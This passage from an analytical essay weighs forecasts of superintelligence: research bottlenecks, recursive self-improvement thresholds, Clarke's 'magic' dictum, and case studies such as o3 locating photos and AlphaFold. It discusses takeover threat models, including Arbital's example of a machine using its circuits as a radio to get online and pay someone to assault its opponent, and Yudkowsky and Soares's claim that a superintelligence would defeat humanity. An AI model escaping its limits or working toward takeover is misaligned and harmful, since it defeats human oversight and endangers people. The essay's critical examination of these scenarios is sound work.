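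A weak link may not stay weak, though. As everything else gets cheaper, whoever improves the remaining step stands to gain more, so more researchers (human or AI) will work on it. Many of the tasks now called bottlenecks are expensive mainly because they need skilled workers. This reply fails only where no amount of effort can speed up the weak link, such as testing whether an implant lasts ten years.

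### What happened when programmers got faster

Software should be a favourable case for the fast view, since programmers do not have to wait for cells to grow. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang (September 2026) compared AI's effects on coding activity and on releases, the finished versions of programs that developers publish. Coding activity rose by as much as 180%, but releases rose by only 30%.

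If the bottleneck formula applied exactly, these figures would imply that coding accounts for about 36% of the work behind a release. Even instant coding would then increase releases by only about 56%. The rest of the work includes deciding what to build, checking that it works and agreeing to publish it.

That estimate is very rough. The 180% is the top of a range, and more activity need not mean that programmers finish the same job faster, since some of the extra code may be of little use. Programmers may also have put more into each release. AI can also take over testing and planning, which would soon make the 36% out of date. Still, the gap is a reason not to assume that when AI speeds up one task, the finished product will arrive correspondingly sooner.

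### Can AI keep making itself faster?

If AI can do AI research, each improvement may help produce the next, and *s* in the bottleneck formula could become very large. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues disagree, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last.

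They measure progress in algorithms by how little computing power it takes to train an AI to a given level. They ask whether this progress could keep speeding up with no more people or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. It depends on elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1% change in another. In their simplest model the condition is

*a* + *bc* > 1.

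Here *a* is the effect of better algorithms on the rate of further improvement if AI gives no help, *c* is their effect on AI's capabilities, and *b* is the effect of those capabilities on the rate of improvement. For example, if *a* is 0.4 and *c* is 0.5, *b* has to be more than 1.2 for improvement to accelerate. Studies of past research in software, farming and computer chips suggest that *a* is less than 1, so improvement accelerates only if AI helps enough.

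Cunningham and colleagues apply this to real systems using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. They estimate that for acceleration to sustain itself, each one-point rise on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since the first coding agents appeared, the actual gain has been about 9% per point. Over ten points, a 15% gain per point would make research about four times as productive, while a 9% gain would make it about 2.4 times as productive. They conclude that self-sustaining acceleration has probably not begun, though the gain per point has been rising and could pass the threshold soon. They describe the estimate as a back-of-the-envelope calculation with vast uncertainty, and it relies partly on reports of how much AI helps engineers.

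AI research has physical bottlenecks of its own. Researchers test new ideas by training models, which takes chips and time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of models, and most of the rest for experiments. Some improvements also have a limit. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double that. For these reasons, Cunningham and colleagues think progress may come in spurts, speeding up while AI improves one part of the process and slowing when another part holds it back.

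The speed of AI progress does not show whether self-improvement will escalate. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a measure similar to the reproduction number of a disease. It compares how strongly AI's improvements feed into further improvements with how quickly further progress gets harder. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI. AI could cross this threshold before anyone noticed an acceleration, just as an epidemic can begin before many people are ill. It could also improve very rapidly without crossing the threshold, for instance because companies were buying more chips.

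An acceleration might also be limited to some fields. Checking whether a new algorithm runs faster takes little time or money, so Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that AI could accelerate in coding and parts of mathematics but not in work where results are harder to check. Fast progress in AI research would then be weak evidence of fast progress in medicine. Even an AI that became far better at everything would at first only increase *s*. The hundred-year project in the earlier example would still take about ten years, unless the AI found a way to do fewer or faster experiments.

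## Does "sufficiently advanced technology looks like magic" support the claim?

A forecaster can answer the argument about slow experiments by suggesting that a superintelligence would find a way around them that nobody can now imagine. If a critic objects that this sounds like magic, the forecaster may quote Clarke. This reply is often only a slogan, but there is a serious argument behind it about which solutions people can recognise when they lack the relevant facts.

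### An air conditioner in the eleventh century

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online reference work covering AI safety, considers how someone in the eleventh century might cool a house. They might run cold river water over surfaces inside it, and their neighbours would see the point at once. But if somebody showed them a sketch of an air conditioner, without running one or explaining how it worked, they would have no reason to think it would cool anything. An air conditioner evaporates a liquid at low pressure indoors, which takes heat from the room, then compresses the vapour so that it gives up the heat outdoors and turns back into liquid. To see why the sketch would work, they would have to know how pressure affects boiling and how electricity can drive a compressor.

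Arbital calls this strong uncontainability. An agent is strongly uncontainable if it knows facts that we don't and can use them to form plans that we couldn't recognise in advance as successful. This is a stronger condition than being hard to predict. A chess player can't predict every move of a computer that plays better than they do, because they could then play equally well by making those moves. But they know the rules, so they can follow the game and recognise checkmate. The eleventh-century householder doesn't know the relevant facts, so they can't tell that the plan would work even while looking at it.

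Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the problem and on whether the agent can affect anything outside it. No machine can surprise a careful player at noughts and crosses, for example, if all it can do is make moves in the game. In a humorous example from Arbital, a machine without that limit uses its own circuits as a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent.

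The householder had the same kind of brain as the people who later invented the air conditioner, but lacked the knowledge that later generations took centuries of experiments to acquire. The example shows that a good plan can depend on facts nobody yet knows, but it does not show that a superintelligence could discover such facts just by thinking.

A proponent can still point out that the present generation almost certainly doesn't know every fact that matters. That is true, but we understand some subjects much better than others. Chemists can be confident that no mixture of ordinary, non-radioactive chemicals will turn lead into gold, because chemical reactions rearrange electrons and leave atomic nuclei unchanged. Nobody can be as confident about what might change a particular person's mind, so it is reasonable to expect more surprises in psychology than in the chemistry of lead.

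### Ladders, helicopters and starships

The blogger Scott Alexander describes a similar argument in *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* (2025). A chimpanzee in a tree might feel sure that no human could reach it, because it could never foresee arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. A superintelligence might likewise get past obstacles that people consider absolute, in ways they could not foresee.

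Alexander also gives a reply from what he calls "sober people", who say that human imagination goes far beyond human ability. People already tell stories about starships they can't build, so a superintelligence that built one would be doing what they expect of someone much smarter. The step from chimpanzee to human might have been a one-time gain, in which case nothing would surprise us as much as a helicopter would surprise a chimpanzee. This is close to Deutsch's view that humans are already above the only threshold that matters.

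The reply works better for goals than for methods, and strong uncontainability concerns methods. People told stories about flying for thousands of years without foreseeing the jet engine. But the chimpanzee example has a weakness too, because whoever tells it already knows that helicopters work. A second chimpanzee might fear that humans would reach it by wishing themselves into the tree. It would be no better at judging that method than the first chimpanzee was at judging helicopters, but wishing does not work.

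### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a version of the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which predicts that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would destroy humanity. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they distinguish "hard calls", details nobody can predict, from "easy calls", outcomes people can predict without the details. Their example is the chess program Stockfish. Anyone can predict that it will beat a human opponent, but nobody can predict its moves. Likewise, they claim to know that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity, but not what strategy it would use or what strange technologies it would invent.

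Yudkowsky and Soares make the same distinction about the fictional ending of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which a superintelligence pushes its technology to the limits of physics. It builds computers the size of stars, for instance, and uses the Earth's oceans as coolant until they boil. In the book's *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they call the exact technologies speculative. They think it is easier to predict that a superintelligence would get close to the physical limits by some means.

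They rightly don't treat the particular technologies as predictions. The chess comparison is less convincing, because people have much better evidence about Stockfish than about superintelligence, which nobody has ever watched compete with humanity. Chess programs have consistently beaten the best humans since the 2000s, in a game with fixed rules where both sides start with the same pieces.

The starting position also matters. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates how well AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, would play without a queen. AlphaZero's chess rating is about 3,500, and a typical grandmaster's is about 2,500. If a pawn is worth about 200 rating points, losing the queen should lower AlphaZero's rating by about 2,000 points to 1,500, making the grandmaster a heavy favourite.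 The calculation is rough, since a piece isn't worth the same number of points to every player, but it shows how an easily predicted outcome can become hard to predict if the stronger player starts with less, as an AI with no factories or money might.

### Newton and the iPhone

Brooks agrees with Clarke that sufficiently advanced technology would look like magic, but he thinks this should make people more suspicious of forecasts. In MIT Technology Review, he imagines bringing Isaac Newton from the late seventeenth century to the present and handing him an iPhone in the chapel of Trinity College, Cambridge. The phone plays a film of the English countryside and church music that Newton knows, then displays his own annotated copy of the *Principia*. Newton had explained optics and gravity, but he never managed to separate chemistry from alchemy, and Brooks doubts that he could give even a rough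 account of how the phone worked.

Newton next sees the phone take photographs, do arithmetic at enormous speed and let him talk to people anywhere in the world. Brooks asks what else Newton would expect it to do. A prism works forever, so Newton might assume that the phone would too. He would have no reason to suspect that the battery needed recharging, because he lived long before Michael Faraday's work on electricity. He might also think that a phone that can produce light without fire can turn lead into gold. Newton would misjudge the phone's limits because he does not know how it works.

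Brooks concludes that people are in Newton's position when they talk about technology far beyond their own. They don't know its limits, so "anything one says about it is no longer falsifiable", which means that no evidence could count against it. He says this happens regularly in debates about artificial general intelligence, where the machine's properties are unknown and it therefore becomes "powerful without limit" in the argument. He objects that nothing in the universe is without limit, and calls such arguments faith-based rather than scientific. (Brooks also wrote in 2017 that AI research was making little progress towards general intelligence. That judgement has aged badly, but his argument about magic does not depend on it.)

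He goes too far when he says that an argument about magical technology can never be refuted. Physicists can refute the claim that a machine will send messages faster than light as firmly as they can refute anything, and a forecast with a date can be tested when the date arrives. His point does apply to a forecaster who answers every objection by saying that the AI will solve the problem. If a critic points out that a proposed machine would overheat, the forecaster says the AI will invent a better way to cool it. If the machine lacks a source of energy, the forecaster says the AI will find one. Each answer might be true, but a forecaster could give the same answers about any machine, including one that could never work.

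Newton also had the phone in his hands, so he could test it. He could leave it switched on and find that it eventually went dark, or put it next to some lead and see whether anything happened. The audience for a forecast can't run such tests on a machine that exists only in a prediction.

A proponent can use the same story against Brooks. Newton might have wrongly called the iPhone impossible if someone had described it to him without showing it. People who don't understand how a technology works have trouble judging what it can do as well as what it can't. The story is therefore a reason to be uncertain about technology that sounds magical, rather than to reject it.

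### Does the dictum stop people asking questions?

John Naughton makes a different complaint in his *Observer* column *Magical thinking and AI*. He calls Clarke's dictum possibly the most pernicious thing Clarke ever said, because it "disables our critical faculties". If something is magic, by definition nobody can explain it, so asking how it works seems pointless. Naughton thinks this affects people who expect AI to destroy humanity as much as those who expect it to transform the world for the better.

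*No such thing as magic*, a reply on the blog Velcro City, shares his low opinion of AI hype but argues that he misreads Clarke in the same way as the enthusiasts he criticises. Clarke spent years debunking claims about the paranormal. On this reading, the law is about observers and gives them no reason to stop asking questions. The blogger adds that Clarke meant stage magic when he wrote "magic", but includes no quotation to prove it.

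The comparison with stage magic is useful whether or not Clarke intended it. When a magician appears to saw an assistant in half, the audience sees a real performance, but nobody is cut. An impressive demonstration of technology can similarly mislead people about what the technology has done.

Several reviewers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book have raised objections close to those of Brooks and Naughton. Aaronson's blog post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, named after the book, praised it and urged governments to be more cautious about AI. But when Aaronson read that the AI releases self-replicating nanotechnology that consumes the Earth's surface within hours or days, a large part of him felt that "there must be practical bottlenecks" that the story left out. A commenter on his post, Evgenii, complained that every such story seems to reduce to "AI is indistinguishable from magic, we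 die".

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's book for offering thought experiments where it needs evidence. It also objects to the book's definition of intelligence as predicting and steering the world, since an economist can understand a market without being able to direct it. A reviewer in Lawfare says the book leaves some questions open, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. A more sympathetic reviewer, in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, agrees with about half of what Yudkowsky and Soares say but thinks the book proves less than it claims.

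Aaronson's objection is the easiest of these to investigate because it concerns a particular step. Someone could estimate how much energy the nanotechnology would need and how quickly it could copy itself. Evgenii's objection is harder to answer with calculations because the book's main claim deliberately leaves the method open. Critics could look for faults in any method Yudkowsky and Soares described, but the two say in advance that the real method would probably be different.

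### Running the dictum backwards

A forecaster who uses Clarke's law to defend a particular device needs its converse, that whatever looks like magic can be built. If A(x) means that x is a sufficiently advanced technology and M(x) means that x looks like magic to us, the law is

∀x (A(x) → M(x)),

and the forecaster needs

∀x (M(x) → A(x)).

The first does not imply the second. Every prime number greater than 2 is odd, but 9 is odd and is not prime.

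"Indistinguishable" may make the mistake easier to miss, because it describes a relation that works in both directions. Halpern makes this point in The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine* and draws a corollary: "Any sufficiently explained magic is indistinguishable from technology." An observer who can't tell a phone from a spell also can't tell a spell from a phone, so a forecaster can't find out which one it is by looking. Halpern's corollary depends on an explanation, which quoting Clarke does not supply.

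Clarke's law implies that any technology that doesn't look like magic to us is not sufficiently advanced in his sense. Many of the best-known forecasts describe technology of this kind. A Dyson sphere, for example, would be enormous, but its purpose is easy to understand, and critics who doubt that anyone will build one are usually thinking about the materials, time and cost. They understand the proposal, unlike a medieval householder looking at an air conditioner, so Clarke's law gives no reason to dismiss their doubts.

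Strong uncontainability is also a problem for anyone who makes detailed forecasts. If people couldn't recognise a superintelligence's best plans in advance, the forecaster can't either. Forecasters who argue that critics know too little to rule out a particular device should explain how they themselves know enough to predict it.

### How much evidence is the look of magic?

Suppose people have proposed 1,000 devices, and 200 of them can be built. A device picked at random then has a 0.2 chance of being buildable. Suppose also that 60% of the buildable devices and 90% of the unbuildable ones look like magic. Then 120 buildable devices and 720 unbuildable ones look like magic, and a device picked at random from these 840 has a 120/840, or about 0.14, chance of being buildable.

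In general, if B means that a device is buildable and M means that it looks like magic, the probability that a magical-looking device is buildable is

P(B | M) = P(M | B) P(B) / [P(M | B) P(B) + P(M | not B) P(not B)].

Looking like magic is evidence that a device can't be built if unbuildable devices are more likely than buildable ones to look that way, and evidence that it can be built if they are less likely to. If both kinds are equally likely to look like magic, the probability stays at 0.2.

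| Chance of looking magical if buildable | Chance of looking magical if not | Probability that a magical-looking device is buildable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

The first row represents a critic who thinks real technology rarely looks like magic and therefore dismisses almost anything that does. Clarke's examples of computers and atomic bombs are a good answer to this view. A critic who raises the first figure from 0.1 to 0.6 because of these examples should consider the device about five times more likely to be buildable.

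In the fourth row, Clarke's law has no exceptions and every buildable device in the collection is advanced enough for it to apply. Even under these assumptions, the probability rises only from 0.20 to 0.22. The law covers only technologies that work, not how often things that could never work also look like magic. A forecaster who treats looking like magic as strong evidence that a device can be built has to argue that unbuildable devices seldom look that way, as in the last row.

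These figures are only illustrations, and nobody has measured the real ones. Some impossible devices look ordinary. Many designs for perpetual motion machines, for example, consist of wheels and weights that a carpenter could make. But it would be strange if impossible devices as a group looked much less magical than possible ones.

### What the Clarke reply can do

The reply is a good answer to anyone who argues that something must be impossible because they can't imagine how it would work. Clarke's example of the atomic bomb shows why that argument fails.

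But quoting Clarke doesn't answer the objections that critics often have in mind when they call a forecast "magic". They may mean that the device would break a known law of physics, in which case the forecaster needs to show that it would not. They may mean that the forecast skips the steps between an idea and a working machine, which was Kelly's objection to thinkism. Or they may be asking how the device would work. A forecaster can sometimes answer that question for a machine that nobody can build yet by using established physics to work out what it could do, which is called exploratory engineering.

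Clarke's examples also support the expectation that advanced AI will produce some surprises. Suppose there are 100 strange ideas for new technologies, each with an independent 2% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. It would be reasonable to bet at even odds that something on the list will work, but not that any particular idea will.

The calculation holds only if the ideas are independent. If all 100 relied on the same doubtful assumption about physics, they might all work or all fail together, and the chance of any success could be as low as 2%. Independence also matters for Yudkowsky and Soares's easy call. A superintelligence with many unrelated ways to reach a goal is likely to reach it even if most of them fail, but it gains much less from having many options if they all need the same slow experiments or scarce materials.

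It is also hard to predict when a surprising technology will arrive. The eleventh-century householder might have correctly expected that people would some day find a better way to cool houses, but could not have known that it would take another eight or nine hundred years.

### People who already seem magical

In the LessWrong post *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low*, a user called Expertium tries to give the word "magic" some definite content. Expertium accepts that no amount of intelligence can override the laws of physics, but argues that ordinary human beings already do things that most people would have called impossible:

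- Trevor Rainbolt, who is famous for playing the location-guessing game GeoGuessr, identified a photograph of plain blue sky as Indonesia and recognised Jordan from its pavement.
- The drug lord Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán ran his business from prison.
- The artist Stephen Wiltshire drew New York on a sheet nineteen feet long after a twenty-minute helicopter flight, with the right number of floors and windows in every building.
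- The chess champion Magnus Carlsen played ten people at once while blindfolded.
- Chris Voss, an FBI negotiator, persuaded two armed bank robbers to surrender, using only a telephone.

Commenters found more ordinary explanations for several of these. While Guzmán was in prison, his brother ran the cartel and associates brought in suitcases of cash to bribe the staff. Bank robbers surrounded by police have good reasons to surrender, so Voss may have needed only to help them see those reasons. Strong chess players already have to picture positions several moves ahead, so playing blindfolded adds less difficulty than it appears to. The Rainbolt video is a selection of his best moments. A player with a one-in-fifty chance of guessing the country from blue sky would be right about twice in a hundred attempts, and a highlights video could show only those two.

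A more basic objection is that most of these people have one very specialised skill, which years of practice may explain better than general intelligence. Expertium replies that persuasion and dealing with enemies are also forms of intelligence, and that language models already combine expert knowledge of many subjects. Another commenter argues that one person with one extreme skill changes little, but a machine with all of these skills would be completely different. That seems right, though it assumes that one machine could acquire them all.

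The examples do show that people are quick to call things impossible. In the probability calculation, they are evidence that achievable feats often look like magic. But Expertium chose only feats that people are supposed to have performed, so we can't tell from the list how often impossible feats also look like magic. To find that out, someone would also have to list the mind readers and fortune tellers who turned out to be frauds.

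### An AI that locates photographs

Scott Alexander's test of an AI on the same guessing game is more informative, because it includes failures. The journalist Kelsey Piper had shown o3, then OpenAI's latest model, a photograph of a beach, and it correctly named Marina State Beach in California. Some people suspected a trick, such as location data hidden in the image file, so Alexander used one dull scene from Google Street View and several old photographs of his own that had never been online. He pasted screenshots of them into a drawing program to remove any hidden data, and flipped them horizontally to make them harder to match with Street View.

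| Photograph | Where it was taken | What o3 guessed |
|---|---|---|
| A flat, featureless plain | Near the border of Texas and New Mexico | The right region, then a point about 110 miles away |
| Rocks and a home-made flag | North of Gorak Shep, Nepal | Within 8 km of a point just north-east of Gorak Shep |
| A student's bedroom | Sonoma State University, California | A large American public university, perhaps Ohio State |
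| A close-up of grass | Westland, Michigan | The Pacific Northwest |
| A close-up of brown water | The Mekong in Thailand | The Ganges, with the Mekong as its fourth choice |
| A suburban house | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota |

o3's guess about the rocks astonished Alexander, who said the test was the first time he had felt like the chimpanzee looking at the helicopter. Yet o3 failed on the house, which seems to offer far more clues. He had expected both the rocks and the bedroom to be too hard, and was right only about the bedroom. His sense of how impossible a task was poorly predicted whether the AI could do it.

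Alexander's readers then ran their own tests, which he collected in *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*. The most thorough used ten photographs. o3 placed four of them correctly or within about 3 kilometres, missed three by between 230 and 760 kilometres, and missed the other three by at least 3,800, including a scene from Illinois that it placed in Japan. The reader noticed that o3 did best at tourist destinations, which are heavily photographed, and Alexander found this the most useful rule of thumb. It also fits the rocks, since they were on a popular trekking route near Everest.

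Comparison with skilled humans makes the feat look less like magic. On one benchmark, the best AI models did about as well as professional players. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, reports a five-round match in which o3 narrowly beat Sam Patterson, a strong player. Patterson made the better guess in three rounds, but o3 won on total score because it was much closer in the other two. Alexander doubts that we can learn much about the hardest pictures from this match. Patterson had not used the long instructions that Piper found improved o3's guesses, and about half of his images contained signs with place names.

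Another reader, Daniel Kang, pointed out that OpenAI had probably trained o3 on similar tasks, since a location is hard to guess but easy to check. People already knew that programs with enough training data could beat experts at a narrow task. Alexander accepted that this might be the explanation, but noted that models with less of this kind of training did almost as well on another benchmark.

In the end, Alexander was a little reassured. The AI seemed to be using clues that people can understand, such as plants, rocks and the colour of the sky, and it failed when a picture contained too few of them. If so, o3 was not strongly uncontainable in this game, because a person could recognise its method as sensible without being able to carry it out as well. This conclusion depends partly on o3's own explanations, which may not describe how it reached its answers. Alexander was dissatisfied with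 its explanation for the featureless plain, because o3 seemed to have settled on the right region with too little evidence. He also wondered whether he was just getting used to something he would have thought incredible a few weeks earlier.

### How strange would the inventions be?

Games also offer some evidence that superhuman plans don't have to be incomprehensible. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* points out that AlphaZero learned chess without studying human games and still rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries. Researchers who looked inside the program found that it calculated many of the things human players do, such as which side has the more valuable pieces. Experts can usually see the point of its moves. It found no secret shortcut to winning, and it lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish.

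The same post predicts that a superintelligence's inventions would look similarly familiar. Any machine needs energy, and people already know the possible sources, such as sunlight, nuclear fuel and the Earth's heat. A perfect design for a fusion power plant would take the AI more than a moment's thought. It would probably start with known ways of confining the fuel, run imperfect simulations and then choose experiments to improve them, as human engineers do, but with fewer mistakes.

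Commenters replied that chess may be a misleading example. In noughts and crosses, perfect play holds no surprises. In chess, a superhuman program's moves are mostly understandable. Go has far more possible positions, and the best Go programs have changed expert opinion more. In a 2016 match, professional commentators at first suspected that a move by DeepMind's program AlphaGo was a mistake, but it turned out to be excellent. If plans get stranger as the range of options grows, plans for the real world might be stranger than anything in Go.

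However, people know the rules of all three games completely, so the games can't show what happens when an AI discovers facts that people don't know. Power stations may be more like chess, because engineers understand the physics of energy well. Living cells are less well understood, and an AI that knew more about them might propose a treatment that no doctor could recognise as one. Even so, doctors could test whether the treatment worked without understanding it, just as the eleventh-century householder could have switched on the air conditioner and felt the cold air.

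## What became of the forecast that AI would master proteins and then build molecular machines?

In 2008 Yudkowsky imagined an AI that mastered proteins and used them to start building machines molecule by molecule. The forecast sounded like magic, but enough time has passed to check part of it. It appeared in his chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and closely resembles the scenario Kelly attacked in his essay on thinkism.

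In the forecast, the AI learns to design proteins that do particular jobs, and ordinary laboratories make them to order. The proteins form a crude molecular machine that can follow instructions. The AI uses it to build a better machine, and repeats this until it has molecular manufacturing, the ability to make complex objects by placing molecules precisely. Yudkowsky thought this might "imaginably" take about a week once the AI could solve the protein problem.

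He imagined a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human one, so a week would give it about 19,000 years' worth of planning. He compared this mind to a civilisation locked in a box that can affect the outside world only through mechanical arms moving a few thousandths of a millimetre a second. Its people would put all their ingenuity into building faster arms. Molecular machines are an obvious candidate, because molecules can react in much less than a billionth of a second.

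Yudkowsky warned that every added detail makes a story less probable, even if more convincing, and he called the scenario just something he had thought of. He expected the AI to look for another path if one failed. He suggested that the nearest comparison for a superintelligence may be that "AIs have magic", in the sense that a wolf can't understand how a gun works. But his scenario has steps that chemists can investigate.

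### Why protein folding looked hopeless

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often a few hundred long, made from 20 main kinds. The chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. The order of the amino acids is usually enough to fix the shape, so in principle someone who knew the order could work out the shape. Doing so is the protein folding problem.

In 1969 the biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein has too many possible shapes to search blindly. If each of 100 amino acids could sit in just three positions relative to its neighbour, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. Trying them all at ten trillion a second would take more than 10²⁷ years, yet many real proteins fold in less than a second. In the 1990s computer scientists proved that simplified versions of the problem are NP-hard, and some people concluded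 that no computer would ever solve it.

Levinthal himself concluded that proteins do not fold by blind search, since some shapes lead naturally to others. The NP-hardness results, like those for the travelling salesman problem, concern the worst cases, and few natural proteins are among them. A cell whose protein folded unreliably would tend to die, so natural selection favoured chains that fold well.

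### What AlphaFold 2 did in 2020

Every two years since 1994, researchers have tested methods for predicting protein shapes in a competition called CASP. The organisers choose proteins whose shapes laboratories have just measured or are about to measure, and competitors predict the shapes without seeing the results.

CASP scores a prediction from 0 to 100 on the Global Distance Test (GDT). The usual version averages the percentages of amino acids placed within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of an atom.) Percentages of 70, 90, 98 and 100, for example, give a score of 89.5. The organisers regarded a prediction that scored about 90 as roughly as good as an experimental result.

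In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4. *Developing an AI solution to 50-year-old protein challenge* (2020) reports an average error of about 1.6 ångströms. On the hardest proteins, those with no similar known structure to copy from, DeepMind (2020) reported a median of 87.0. The first version of AlphaFold had won this category two years earlier with roughly 60. In the assessors' overall ranking, AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 and the next best group scored 90.8.

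The people who had expected AI to solve the problem were right, and it happened only twelve years after Yudkowsky's chapter. It also didn't take a superintelligence, since AlphaFold 2 could only predict protein shapes.

### The experiments behind the prediction

AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven. The archive's American managers estimate that measuring a structure again would cost about $100,000 on average. At that rate, the whole collection would cost about $17 billion. Many proteins appear in it more than once, and *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) puts the number of different proteins at around 100,000, each of which took months or years of work.

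AlphaFold 2 also used evidence from evolution. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only if the other changes to match. Comparing the same protein across thousands of species can therefore show which parts of the chain probably touch. The program looked for such patterns in large databases of genetic sequences, which laboratories had also spent decades compiling.

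Kelly could fairly say that AlphaFold 2 did not reach the answer by thinking. But the result also shows how much can be learned from one set of experiments. In 2022 DeepMind published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, which would have taken many thousands of years to measure at the old rate. A faster mind might also have needed less data. In 2011 D. E. Shaw Research used a specially built supercomputer to simulate twelve small proteins folding, starting from the forces between atoms, and got shapes close to the measured ones.

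AlphaFold 2 left much of the biology unsolved. It predicts a protein's final shape but not how the chain folds into it, and it usually gives a single shape for proteins that work by moving between several. DeepMind's first survey of human proteins had confident predictions for only 58% of the amino acids, partly because many stretches of protein have no fixed shape. Later versions can also predict how proteins fit together with DNA and small molecules such as drugs. But biologists can't tell from a protein's shape alone what it does in a living cell.

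### From predicting proteins to designing them

The AI in Yudkowsky's forecast needed more than AlphaFold 2 because it had to design proteins, which means starting with a job and finding a chain of amino acids that would do it.

Designing a protein can be easier than predicting how a natural one folds, because designers can choose chains that fold in simple, reliable ways. The engineer K. Eric Drexler made this point in the 1981 paper where he first proposed using proteins to build molecular machines. In 2003, 17 years before AlphaFold 2, a group led by David Baker at the University of Washington made a stable protein with a shape nobody had found in nature. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold.

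AI has made protein design much faster. RFdiffusion, which Baker's group published in 2023, was trained to restore known protein structures that had been scrambled a little at a time. It can turn a random cloud of points into a new protein shape. A second program chooses amino acids that should fold into that shape, and AlphaFold predicts whether they will. Roughly a fifth of the designs the group tested for binding to particular natural proteins worked. Earlier methods often required testing thousands of designs.

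Some designed proteins are already useful. In 2022 South Korea approved a COVID-19 vaccine built on one. In 2025 Baker and his colleagues reported proteins that protected mice from a deadly snake toxin, and enzymes that carry out a multi-step reaction, though more slowly than the best natural enzymes. They had also made protein axles that sit inside protein rings, like the parts of a tiny motor, but nothing drove the axles round.

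By 2026, designers could make individual proteins for many purposes, but they still had to test them in a laboratory. None of these designs comes close to Yudkowsky's scenario, which needs many proteins that work together as a programmable machine and can build other machines.

### What Drexler calculated

The machines at the end of the scenario come from Drexler, who popularised them in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and analysed them in *Nanosystems* (1992). Since nobody could build them, he relied on exploratory engineering. He described the machines in enough detail to calculate what they could do, and left wide margins for anything he couldn't calculate exactly.

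The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) compares this work to that of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian schoolteacher who studied space travel by rocket in 1903. A rocket gains speed according to the equation

*v* = *u* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁),

where *u* is the speed of its exhaust, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are its mass before and after it burns its fuel. Reaching orbit takes about 8 kilometres a second. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4, so the rocket has to weigh about six times as much at launch as it does in orbit, or rather more after allowing for gravity and air. With an exhaust speed of only 1 kilometre a second, it would have to weigh about 3,000 times as much. The equation thus shows which rockets are worth trying, although it does not tell anyone how to build an engine that won't melt. The first satellite went up 54 years later.

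Drexler did similar calculations for a factory small enough to stand on a desk. Tiny arms inside it would press reactive molecules together at chosen points, a process called mechanosynthesis. Conveyors would carry the products to larger arms, which would assemble them into larger parts. An arm a million times shorter than an ordinary one, moving at the same speed, completes its stroke in a millionth of the time, so Drexler expected such factories to be enormously productive for their weight.

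An obvious worry is that heat makes everything at this scale shake. The typical error in an arm's position is about

√(*kT*/*s*),

where *T* is the temperature, *k* is the constant in Landauer's formula and *s* is the arm's stiffness. For a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre at room temperature, this comes to about 0.02 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. A stiff enough arm could therefore aim at one atom and rarely hit the next. This is why Drexler wanted to build with diamond and similar materials, which are far stiffer than proteins. But the calculation assumes that the arm exists.

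### Fat fingers, sticky fingers and magic fingers

The best-known critic of these machines was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon. He argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that a machine placing atoms one at a time would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms around the reaction, but that the fingers would be too fat to fit and atoms would stick to them. He wrote that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers", a passage that the Foresight Institute, which Drexler cofounded, quotes in arguing against him.

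Drexler replied in a 2003 open letter that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position reactive molecules, whose atoms would stay attached to their neighbours without anything extra to hold them. Enzymes and ribosomes, which living cells use to make molecules, don't need fingers either. *Chemical & Engineering News* then published this letter and three more, with an introduction by Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

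Smalley accepted that enzymes can do precise chemistry, but said they work only in water. A machine that relied on them couldn't make anything that water would destroy, and biology has never made a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. Smalley asked what other kind of chemistry Drexler had in mind, if any.

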